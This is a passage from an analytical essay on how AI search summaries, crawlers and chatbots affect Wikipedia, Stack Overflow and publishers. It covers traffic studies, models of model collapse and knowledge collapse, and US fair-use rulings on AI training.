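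The people whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked on even fewer outside links, 0.36 per search, although the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. Many dropped out or installed other software to get around the redirect, so the result comes from the unusually patient people who remained. It is tentative evidence of what might happen if Google made AI Mode the standard page.

Agarwal and Sen also asked people afterwards how satisfied they were with Google, how good the information was and how easily they had found it. People with and without Overviews gave almost identical scores. The researchers conclude that Overviews divert traffic from websites without measurably improving search.

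However, a satisfaction survey can miss small benefits. The average person in the experiment made about 98 searches in two weeks, of which about 41 would have had an Overview. If each Overview saved ten seconds, that person would have saved about seven minutes in total. Few people would rate Google higher for that, but it is still a benefit, and people who read the Overview and didn't click had presumably learned enough. So searchers probably gain a little from Overviews.

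### Google's defense

Google denies that Overviews hurt websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) summarizes its case. Google argues that summaries make searching easier, so people may search more, and that the links in them lead people to helpful pages. It also claims that visitors who click through are more valuable. The example of Google News gives the argument some support. Publishers had similar worries about that service, but when it became unavailable in Spain, traffic to Spanish publishers fell.

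The experiment doesn't support Google's case for Overviews. People searched about as often with them as without. Over two weeks, those who saw Overviews made about 16 outside clicks from the affected searches, and those who didn't made 7.6 more. The remaining visitors were no better either, since Agarwal and Sen's later analysis found no difference in how long visitors stayed on a site or how often they left immediately. Links inside Overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks, and the counts in the table already include them.

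A better argument for Google is that, without Overviews, some of its users might have moved to ChatGPT, and chatbots send websites even fewer visitors. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, cites Stanford research that put the click-through rate at 0.33% for chatbots and 8.6% for Google Search. Two weeks of data can't settle whether those users would have left. If Google introduced Overviews to keep them, the experiment overstates how much traffic websites lost through Google's decision, but not how much they lost to language models overall, because those readers would have used a model either way.

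Some sites may gain from Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found more comments and more commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to Overviews. Overviews cite Reddit unusually often, and Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google. This relationship looks more like mutualism, although some of Reddit's shareholders have sued the company over traffic they believe it lost to Overviews.

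### How many readers has Wikipedia lost?

Wikipedia is a good place to test this because it publishes its traffic and has the same articles in many languages. Google made Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin doing so in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used that delay to compare monthly traffic to about 500,000 English articles with traffic to their German versions, which they used to estimate what English traffic would have been without Overviews.

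| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones kept 89.2%, so English readership fell by roughly 5.5% relative to German (84.3 / 89.2 ≈ 94.5%). The published estimate is 5.45%, or about 100 million visits a month, and a similar comparison with French gives 4.82%. Attributing the whole English decline to Overviews would make their effect look nearly three times as large. Most of that decline also occurred in German, where Overviews weren't yet standard, and may partly reflect the time of year.

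The figures of about 5% and 38% measure different things. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the entire fall, their visits from search engines fell by about 14%, close to the 16% to 19% in the browser experiment. This calculation is rough because Google extended Overviews to other countries during 2024 and showed them for only some searches. Agarwal and Sen also point out that a comparison of this kind can't rule out some other event that affected only English pages.

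Readership has since fallen further. Between March and August 2025, people viewed 8% fewer Wikipedia pages than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) gives the same 8% fall for 2025 as a whole and an 11.7% fall for the first five months of 2026. In May 2026, people viewed 12.4 billion pages, the lowest monthly figure since the current records began in 2015. These figures are estimates, because some bots pose as people. For example, a surge of apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots.

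Henner, a former chair of the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks AI has mostly sped up an older decline in readership. In an essay that Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper republished in January 2026, he argues that younger people scroll through videos and fragments and have little use for an encyclopedia. Wikimedia's page views fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%.

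The comparison with internet users is weakened by one Wikipedia editor's reply that many of the new users live in places that Wikipedia barely serves or can't reach. Pew Research Center notes that China has blocked it since 2019. Henner's yearly figures also only partly support his argument. With page views in 2016 set at 100, they stood at 99 in 2021, 94 in 2022, 98 in 2023, 97 in 2024 and 91 in 2025. The dip in 2022 came almost entirely before ChatGPT, which supports him, but readership then recovered. The largest single-year drop came in 2025 (a figure based on an incomplete year), and the decline then got steeper.

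A slow change in habits between generations would not normally cause such an abrupt fall. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that visits from Google fell by 22% between 2022 and 2025, enough to explain nearly all of the human traffic lost over that period. Changing habits may well explain why Wikipedia stopped growing long ago. AI answers are more likely to be the main cause of the losses since 2024, though nobody has yet used a proper comparison group to measure how much of the 2026 decline they caused.

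### What a lost reader costs

Wikipedia sells no advertising, so losing readers doesn't directly reduce its income, but its donors and editors come from its readership. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that it has 1.5 billion readers a month, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. If readership fell by 8% and the proportion of readers who donate or edit stayed the same, Wikipedia would lose about 616,000 donors and 22,000 editors. The true loss would probably be smaller, because readers who only wanted a single fact, such as a date of birth, were never likely to donate or edit. The plan describes traffic from Google as in "structural decline", and a guide to the plan in The Signpost (2026) lists a target of keeping the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

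Most of this loss is ordinary competition. A person who wants the boiling point of ethanol chooses the quicker source, and Wikipedia's license allows anyone to reuse its articles. Henner concedes that Wikipedia's content is probably reaching more people than ever through search pages and chatbots, which is the purpose of a charity for free knowledge. But those people don't visit the site, so Wikipedia can't ask them for money or help.

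A commercial publisher has a stronger complaint, because it loses income when it loses visits. Google has been adding advertisements to AI Overviews, so some of that income may be going to Google. Readers leave because they prefer the summary, which is ordinary competition, but that doesn't justify Google's free use of material from the sites it competes with.

### Who pays for the crawlers?

The cost of serving crawlers is much easier to classify. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) explains why bots cost more to serve than people. The Wikimedia Foundation keeps copies of popular articles in data centers around the world, so the nearest one can supply them cheaply. A crawler requests every page, including those that nobody has opened for months, and the system has to fetch those from a central data center, which costs more.

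Bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, bots caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as people did. Bandwidth for images, video and other media also grew by 50% from January 2024, largely because bots were collecting images to train AI models.

This extra load leaves less capacity for surges in traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Traffic on the network doubled, some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues say the system should have coped easily, but that the bots had left it with less spare capacity.

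The 65% covers all bots, including those of search engines, so AI developers aren't responsible for all of it. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that the share of traffic from bots that identify themselves fell from a peak of 23.8% in October 2023 to 18.4% in March 2026. Automated traffic that doesn't identify itself, which websites can't easily charge for, rose from about 4% in 2021 to 20.4% in September 2025.

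Much of the strain from crawling is avoidable. The programmer Willison (2025) sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia, because it offers its text as bulk downloads, which put far less load on its servers. An editor commenting on the Foundation's account replied that this doesn't work for pictures. Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for more than a decade, so developers who wanted them had no gentler way to get them. Mueller accepted that bulk downloads might help researchers, but answered that crawlers also take material already available in that form. They even crawl Wikimedia's bug tracker and code review system.

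This is an external cost by any normal definition, because the developer gets the data and the user gets the answer while Wikipedia's donors pay to deliver the pages. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue in *Mining the commons* that those donors have been subsidizing commercial AI without knowing it. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others have since agreed to pay for access. Mueller and colleagues give no figure in dollars, so nobody outside the Foundation can say how large the subsidy was. Henner's figures imply that the Foundation has yearly revenue of about $190 million, so it can absorb the cost more easily than a volunteer project can. According to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025), many open-source software projects are struggling with the same load and are in no position to sue.

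### Pages taken and visitors returned

Websites have long let search engines crawl their pages in return for visitors. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, measures this exchange by counting the pages a company's crawlers take for each visitor the company sends back. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that Google's ratio rose from 2 to 1 in 2020 to 6 to 1 in 2024 and 18 to 1 by mid-2025. The 2025 ratios for AI companies were much higher, at 118 to 1 for Perplexity, 887 to 1 for OpenAI and nearly 50,000 to 1 for Anthropic, according to Cloudflare figures that Henner quotes.

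These ratios can rise because a company crawls more pages or because it sends fewer visitors. Suppose Google takes 6,000 pages from a site and sends it 1,000 visitors. The ratio triples to 18 to 1 if Google triples its crawling, which raises the site's hosting bill, or if it sends only 333 visitors, which lowers the site's income. Anthropic's ratio is enormous partly because a company that collects pages for training has no reader who might click on a link. The ratios measure how few visitors the crawlers' owners send for each page they take, but not what a site would have earned without the crawlers.

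### Do people contribute less?

Wikipedia's figures on contributions are mixed. According to Henner, about 317,000 people a month registered as new users of Wikimedia's sites in 2016, compared with 286,000 in 2021 and 202,000 in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of that fall came after 2021. But registered users made about 21.4 million edits a month in 2025, almost the same as in 2021 and 37% more than in 2016. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and colleagues of popular, recently created articles. Those that most resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more readers after its launch, but the evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers, which is still mostly a forecast.

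Since 2008, programmers have posted and answered questions on Stack Overflow, creating a searchable public archive that AI developers have used to train models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared the site with similar ones in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't readily available. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites, according to *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025).

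Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site until November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. By then, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the earlier trend. They also used a language model to sort by difficulty 54,600 questions about Python, the most popular language on the site. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% before ChatGPT to about 6.7%, and the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

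A larger share of a much smaller total can still be a smaller number. Suppose that without ChatGPT people would have posted 1,000 Python questions a week, in the same proportions as before, and that they now post 200.

| Difficulty | Questions expected without ChatGPT | Questions now |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 335 | 13 |
| Intermediate | 533 | 70 |
| Advanced | 150 | 108 |

The published shares don't add up to exactly 100%, so these counts are approximate. On these assumptions, nearly all the basic questions have disappeared, and there are fewer advanced ones too, even though they now make up over half the total. But the fall in advanced questions depends on the assumed 80% fall in Python questions. If Python questions had fallen by 70% instead, there would be about 161 advanced ones, slightly more than before. We can't tell from the shares alone whether programmers now post more hard questions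 or fewer.

It is also unclear how much harder the questions have become. Han and colleagues measured the complexity of the code people included by counting the points where a program branches. Across 13 programming languages, complexity rose by about 4.9% relative to the earlier trend. That is a far smaller change than the tripling of the share of advanced questions would suggest, though a question can be difficult without containing complicated code.

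The pattern of losses suggests that AI is the main cause. Basic questions disappeared fastest on subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered thoroughly, where models had the most text to learn from. The trend for basic questions on rarely discussed subjects showed no significant change. Popular programming languages also lost more questions than obscure ones, and there was no similar shift between well-covered and rare subjects in the earlier period from 2019 to 2022.

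This also means that less knowledge has been lost than the 80% suggests. Another question about how to loop through a list adds almost nothing to the archive, while a good question about new software can add something that isn't in any model's training data. However, Han and colleagues counted questions, which become useful to others only when someone answers them.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) groups 926,739 users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT's release. Only 2.2% were habitual answerers, people with at least ten posts of which at least 80% were answers. In the year after the release, they wrote fewer answers than their earlier trend implied. They asked about as many questions as before, but more of them were about new subjects.

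People who had mainly asked questions did the opposite, asking less and answering more. Their answers became more like ChatGPT's, despite Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written posts, and questioners accepted a smaller share of them. The experts may have answered less partly because there were fewer questions to answer. Whatever the cause, counting answers alone would miss the shift toward people whose answers were accepted less often.

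A public answer to a programmer's question also helps everyone who later searches for the same problem, which economists would call a positive externality. That benefit is lost when the programmer asks a chatbot in private. The programmer does nothing wrong and doesn't burden anyone the way a crawler does, but the loss should be weighed against the hours that chatbots save when judging whether programmers are better off than they would have been without the models.

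Programmers probably benefit overall when their problems are old and common, since models have already learned the answers and give them instantly. They may not benefit with new software, because models still need people to post fixes for its bugs, and Stack Overflow's regular answerers have started to write less.

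## Could a loss of human writing leave everyone worse off?

When people stop writing for the public, readers lose first. Users of language models may lose later, because developers have less new text to train on. In 2026 several researchers published mathematical models of such losses. They proved that everyone can end up worse off under certain conditions, but nobody has yet measured whether those conditions hold.

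### Parasites that weaken their hosts

Biologists long assumed that parasites would evolve to become harmless, because harming a host also harms the parasite that depends on it. According to *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, that consensus ended in the 1980s, when biologists began to link the harm a parasite does to how fast it spreads. A strain that multiplies faster infects more new hosts each week, but its host has less time to pass it on.

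Suppose a mild strain infects one new host a week for ten weeks, a harsher one infects three a week for four weeks, and the deadliest infects five in the single week before its host dies. They infect 10, 12 and 5 hosts in total, so the second strain spreads most even though it shortens its host's life. According to *War and peace*, a review of social behavior in infections, natural selection generally favors an intermediate level of exploitation when the drawbacks of exploiting a host rise faster than the benefits.

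An AI developer that depends on websites likewise has some reason to keep them alive, but that reason is weakened because all developers draw on the same web. A developer that sends readers back to its sources bears the whole burden, while its rivals share the benefit.

The researcher Dario Taraborelli named this problem the "paradox of reuse" in a 2015 talk. Google had begun to answer questions on its results page with text from Wikipedia. The more useful Wikipedia became to Google, the less reason people had to visit Wikipedia, which relies on its visitors for donations and new editors. Vincent's *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition* applied the argument to chatbots soon after ChatGPT's release. If one in 100 people who searched for a programming answer used to become a contributor, a chatbot could reduce that number to zero. Vincent argued that the models were undermining the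 supply of human writing they depend on.

Losing readers doesn't always mean losing writers. Most Wikipedia readers want a quick fact, while many editors write because they enjoy it or want to give something back, as Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*. *Good Question!* (2026), a study of feedback on online contributions, cites research on Reddit's programming communities, which have stronger social ties than Stack Overflow and saw no comparable drop in activity. It also cites the case of photographers on the site Unsplash, who uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures went into an AI training set. They may have objected to the reuse itself, in which case sending them more visitors wouldn't have helped.

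A source of text can also grow with fewer contributors. On Korean Wikipedia, an AI tool called WikiVault let a small number of experienced editors produce much more, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026). But those editors learned to judge articles by doing the kind of work that the tool may now replace, so it is unclear how new editors will learn to do so.

### The collaboration game

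In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) study what happens when AI-written text gets into training data and makes later models worse. In their game, people work in pairs on a joint product, such as a report. Each person chooses to do the work themselves, use AI or do nothing. A contribution benefits both partners equally, but only the person who makes it bears the burden.

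In the paper's main example, human work costs the person who does it 2 and gives each partner a benefit of 2.25. If both partners do human work, each receives a benefit of 4.5 (b in the paper) and has 2.5 left after the cost. Without AI, everybody works, because a person's own work gives them 0.25 more than it costs, whatever their partner does.

Using AI costs only 1.5. If both partners use it, each receives a benefit a, which falls as AI spreads:

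a = b − m·x

Here x is the share of people who use AI, and m is the strength of model collapse.

Suppose m = 2. The first person to switch to AI saves 0.5 and loses nothing in quality, so others follow until half of them use AI. By then a has fallen to 4.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.5, so an AI contribution gives each partner 1.75. Its maker keeps 0.25 after the cost of 1.5, the same as with human work, so nobody gains by switching. Everyone gets 0.25 from their own contribution and, on average, 2 from their partner's, for a total of 2.25, down from 2.5 without AI.

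If m = 0.4, AI remains the better choice even when everyone uses it. Its quality falls only to 4.1, and everyone ends up with 4.1 − 1.5 = 2.6, more than they had without it. The table also includes a case between these two.

| Strength of collapse (m) | Share who end up using AI | AI quality (a) | Average payoff (2.5 without AI) | Share that would be best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 4.1 | 2.6 | 62.5% |
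| 0.8 | 100% | 3.7 | 2.2 | About 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 3.5 | 2.25 | 12.5% |

People do slightly worse with m = 0.8 than with m = 2. With m = 0.8, they all keep using AI although its quality has fallen by 0.8 and it saves them only 0.5. The last column shows that some AI use is better than none in all three cases. Even with m = 2, a complete ban would be the wrong remedy, because the average payoff peaks at about 2.53 when one person in eight uses AI.

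When people would otherwise skip a chore, such as documenting computer code, AI can only make them better off. If b is 3.5, people who do the work themselves get back 1.75, less than the 2 they put in, so without AI nobody works and everyone gets nothing. With AI and m = 2, a quarter of people use it and the average payoff rises to 0.375.

Habit can turn this benefit into a loss. Baumann and colleagues consider people who use the same method for chores, where AI helps, and for work like poetry, where it does harm. In their example, the net loss from AI grows from 0.12 to 0.75 as the share of time spent on chores rises from zero to about 56%. Above 62.5%, AI becomes beneficial, because without it these people would have stopped working altogether.

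### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes the example with m = 2. Suppose b is more than twice the cost of human work, so people would do the task if AI weren't available. If they settle into a stable mixture of human and AI work once it is available, AI always lowers the average payoff. The loss equals the share of people using AI multiplied by what each of them saves, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Quality doesn't have to fall linearly, but AI must be cheaper than human work, and its quality must be falling with use at the point where people settle.

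The loss arises because the user doesn't bear all the damage. In the mixture, someone who uses AI saves 0.5 and loses 0.5 from the poorer product, while their partner also loses 0.5 but saves nothing. If people worked alone and bore the whole drop in quality themselves, AI use would stop at 25% and the average payoff would be 2.5, the same as without AI, because falling quality would have used up all the benefit.

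Baumann and colleagues regard a stable mixture of human and AI work as a sign of harm, but this doesn't follow outside their game. Their players are identical, so only falling quality can stop them all from switching to AI. Real people differ, so someone who writes well may write her own reports while a colleague who writes poorly uses AI.

The game also leaves out the firms that sell the AI. Suppose 0.5 of the AI's cost of 1.5 is a subscription fee. Half the population pays it, so the firms collect 0.25 per person, equal to the average loss. Before the firms' own expenses, the loss would be a transfer from users to developers, which fits the definition of parasitism better than a game in which everyone loses.

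### Other ways to lose

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a bleaker result without assuming that AI gets worse. In their account, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People learn mainly to deal with their own cases, but they also add a little to general knowledge, as when an engineer fixes a bug and posts the solution. Accurate AI advice about the particular case removes most of the reason to learn, so people add less to general knowledge.

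General knowledge also goes out of date. In the paper's formula, its accuracy X changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + new learning) + change in the world

Suppose X is 4. Each period, new learning adds 1 to X, and change in the world then adds 0.05 to 1/X. Since 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, or 1/4, X stays at 4. If AI halves new learning, X falls to about 3.7 after one period and eventually to about 2.9.

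The decline may go further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own cases and so learn even less. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the reward for learning. If a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by less than 4%, general knowledge shrinks but settles above zero. If it cuts effort by more than 4%, there is a tipping point below which general knowledge disappears, and once AI is accurate enough, general knowledge disappears whatever level it starts from.

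For this second case, they derive a two-phase policy. The government suspends AI advice until people have rebuilt general knowledge, then permanently caps the accuracy of the advice. If general knowledge is still plentiful, the first phase is unnecessary. Setting the cap would be risky because, for very large communities, their formulas put the best accuracy at more than 80% of the level that causes total collapse, and nobody has measured either level. A safer policy would be to improve the sharing of human knowledge, which they prove always makes people better off.

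Kallel and El Louadi (2026) note in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the elasticity that decides between these outcomes hasn't been measured either. They add that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems and share what they find. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap, which leaves out older people who teach younger ones. The model's main version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 contradict. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI make discoveries. General knowledge then never disappears, though more accurate advice still reduces it.

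*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Lundström-Imanov, 2026) attributes the loss to the market for training data. Buyers can't reliably tell human text from machine text, so machine text gets into training sets and lowers the quality of later models. In the paper's simulation, quality falls by 2% over ten generations of models when a tenth of the data is machine-written, and by 36% when half is. The main remedy is a subsidy for human data. Watermarks and compulsory disclosure of where data came from would also help.

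This argument is weaker than the other two. Lundström-Imanov only sketches the proofs and gives the best subsidy as KL/(2κ), where KL measures how far machine text has drifted from human text and κ is the harm done by each unit of drift. If κ doubled, the recommended subsidy would halve, although a subsidy meant to prevent harm would normally grow with the harm.

Baumann and colleagues propose remedies that overlap with these. They want developers to detect and label AI-written text so that it doesn't enter training data untracked, and they want institutions to preserve rewards for human work. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) recommends taxing AI when AI firms compete but subsidizing it when a few firms dominate, because those firms already restrain themselves too much.

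### Does AI get worse as more people use it?

So far, models have improved as their use has spread. In *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, Vincent and Pham ask whether this means the earlier warnings were a false alarm. The improvement alone can't answer that, because better chips and training methods could hide the damage from worse data. We would need to know how good the same models would be if people had gone on writing as before.

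Developers can break part of the link between use and quality by filtering their data, though filtering cannot replace text that people never wrote. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves for simple text generators that selecting for quality, correctness or novelty preserves complex patterns, while republishing whatever is typical gradually removes them. Patel and Han's experiments with small models, described earlier, provide some evidence that filtering works in practice, since newer public training sets greatly reduced the computing needed to reach a given test score. This reduction is hard to reconcile with a large m, though better filters may have hidden some decline in the raw text.

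In the collaboration game, quality depends only on how many people use AI now, as if developers had to replace each model even when the new one is worse. In practice, developers can return to an old model or use their archives of human text, which limits how far quality can fall on subjects that don't change.

Paying creators for training data can keep them supplying it even when they lose customers to AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI trained on it. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to protect creators' sales, because creators who earn too little leave and take their data with them. If it does pay, it can raise the price of their work and shift sales to AI without losing the data. Creators earn more, but consumers are worse off. AI quality stays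 the same, so their loss in this model doesn't come from collapse.

In mathematics and programming, wider use might improve AI, because AI developers can train on the attempts that pass a check. Vincent and Pham argue that almost everyone who uses a coding agent produces valuable data. That data goes to the AI company instead of a public site, which they call "quasi-enclosure". The public still benefits while access is cheap, but the company can raise the price or withdraw the service at any time. The public archive could therefore shrink without AI getting worse.

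So m is unlikely to be large for mathematics, code and settled facts. The risk is greater for new facts that no program can check. Developers might have to pay people to find these out.

### What to measure

Researchers could estimate m by training identical models on equal amounts of text from different years, filtered the same way. They would then compare subjects where writers adopted AI early with subjects where they adopted it late. If models trained on newer text did worse mainly in the subjects where writers adopted AI early, AI use would be the likely cause.

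Theorem 1 also implies a testable prediction. Where people mix human and AI work, the human work must be worth more than the AI work by twice what AI saves. If AI saves someone an hour on a joint report, the human version should be worth two hours' work more to the partners combined than the AI version. If they can't tell the versions apart in a blind comparison, something other than collapse explains the mixture.

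Researchers could measure the elasticity of effort by giving trainees AI advice of randomly varied accuracy and recording how much they learn and share. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, but the threshold of 4 refers to the response of effort to the reward for learning, so a study would also have to measure how much AI reduces that reward.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that the fall in questions on Stack Overflow can't show whether people have stopped working out solutions or have only stopped doing so in public. AI companies could help answer this by publishing how often their users solve problems that no public page covers. Researchers could then check how many of those solutions ever appear in public.

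## Are writers and publishers paid for what models use?

AI firms pay some publishers for text, mostly large ones that could afford to sue, and use most other text without asking or paying. The firms say US copyright law allows this, and courts have partly agreed. But lawful copying can still leave a writer worse off, and the test for parasitism depends less on whether the copying is legal than on whether anyone compensates the writer for the loss.

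### Learning, taking and consent

Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, makes the most forceful case for payment. His newspaper is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a speech to news executives in June 2026, he says an AI model needs talent, computing power, energy and data, and that AI firms pay for the first three but take the data "without consent or compensation". US private investment in AI reached nearly $350 billion in 2025, and he estimates that less than half of 1% of it, or under $1.75 billion, goes to the people who create the data. The estimate is rough because most deals are confidential. He thinks AI firms have adopted a "more overtly parasitic posture" than Spotify, which at least pays musicians.

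Defenders of the firms reply that reading doesn't use up a text. Any number of people and models can read the same article, while a chip can run in only one data center at a time, so every buyer needs its own. This is a good argument for charging little for one more reading, but someone still has to pay for the writing, just as Spotify pays for songs even though listening doesn't use them up. The Times spent over $2 billion in 2025 to produce nearly half a million articles, photos, videos and podcasts, or more than $4,000 apiece.

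Defenders also point out that people learn from what they read and owe the authors nothing. But a human reader has usually bought or borrowed the book, and even a prolific novelist can write only a limited number of books. The comparison justifies what a model learns better than it justifies how its developer got the books or how much the model can then produce.

Their third argument is that copyright protects expression and not facts. Anyone may report in their own words what the Times has discovered, and rival newspapers always have. Sulzberger answers that a chatbot can report those facts only because its developer copied whole articles, wording included. Both sides have a point, because the right to restate a fact doesn't include a right to copy an entire article to extract it, which requires permission or a legal exception.

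Consent is separate from payment. Wikipedia's editors agree in advance to free reuse and earn nothing from it, while a compulsory licensing scheme would pay writers who had never consented. Sulzberger cites a study in which about 30% of visits by AI crawlers broke a site's explicit restrictions, so the developers in those cases can't claim they took silence for consent.

### How US judges apply fair use

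In the United States, AI firms rely on fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to allow "transformative" copying, which serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites, and had bought printed books in bulk, mostly used, and scanned them. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the 2025 ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, explains that the court judged the training separately from the library of copies that Anthropic kept. Judge William Alsup found the training "quintessentially transformative" and compared it to an aspiring writer's reading. The authors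 hadn't alleged that Claude gave users any of their text. Alsup also allowed the scanning of purchased books, but found that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026. AP (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book for some 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. The $1.5 billion is close to Sulzberger's upper estimate of what the entire industry spends on data in a year.

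However, the settlement doesn't set a price for training. If Anthropic had bought a used copy of each of the 482,000 books for $10, it would have spent about $4.8 million, plus the cost of scanning. Under Alsup's ruling, it would have owed the authors nothing, and they would have earned no royalties on the used copies.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books taken from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but more reluctantly. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that he rejected Alsup's comparison of models to student writers. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, he reasoned that people don't read books the way a model does, by extracting statistical patterns.

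Chhabria was more concerned about what he called market dilution. A model can produce huge numbers of competing works without copying any particular book. He doubted this would hurt famous authors, but thought it could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed" (quoted in Publishers Weekly, *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*). The authors in this case lost because they had barely raised the argument. Chhabria expected authors with better evidence would often win. Alsup had refused to count this kind of competition as harm.

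Suppose a romance novelist sells 5,000 books a year and earns $2 on each. If readers replace a fifth of those purchases with machine-written romances, she loses $2,000 a year, even if none of the machine-written books contains a sentence of hers. But she would lose the same amount if the developer had left her novels out and trained on everyone else's. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, calls individual rights a poor fit for such collective harms in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). That is a sound objection to a lawsuit by one novelist, but novelists as a group may still have lost money.

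### Does a lost license fee count as harm?

Authors also say that free training deprives them of fees they could have charged. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count this, partly because the argument is circular. An author loses a fee only if the law entitles her to charge one, which is what the court has to decide. But Sag (2025) reports in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the trial judge in that earlier case did count harm to a market for AI training data.

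The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, says a market for licensing training material exists and lists deals between AI firms and news agencies, publishers, photo libraries and record companies. Sag disagrees, arguing that a firm may sign a license to gain access to material or avoid a lawsuit, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Meta tried to license books but gave up because it was harder than expected.

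Sag is probably right about the whole web, where nobody could find the owner of every forum post. But the owners of books can mostly be found, since claims were filed for nine in ten of the books in the Anthropic settlement. Chhabria was also unimpressed by Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for text would harm the public.

### Competitors and news archives

ROSS, an AI startup, lost the appeal in its case with Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS wanted to build a rival service that answered plain-language questions with passages from judgments. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. They based thousands of the questions on headnotes.

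In September 2026, a federal appeals court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Westlaw's headnotes are original enough for copyright and that ROSS's copying of 2,243 of them was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that ROSS had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial...* (2026), the judges treated the training as an intermediate step toward a rival product and called it "minimally transformative at best".

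ROSS's program retrieved passages and wrote nothing of its own. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case. The ruling is therefore less of a threat to general chatbots than to products that do the same job for the same customers as their source. An AI Overview that answers a reader's question from a news story is fairly close to such a product.

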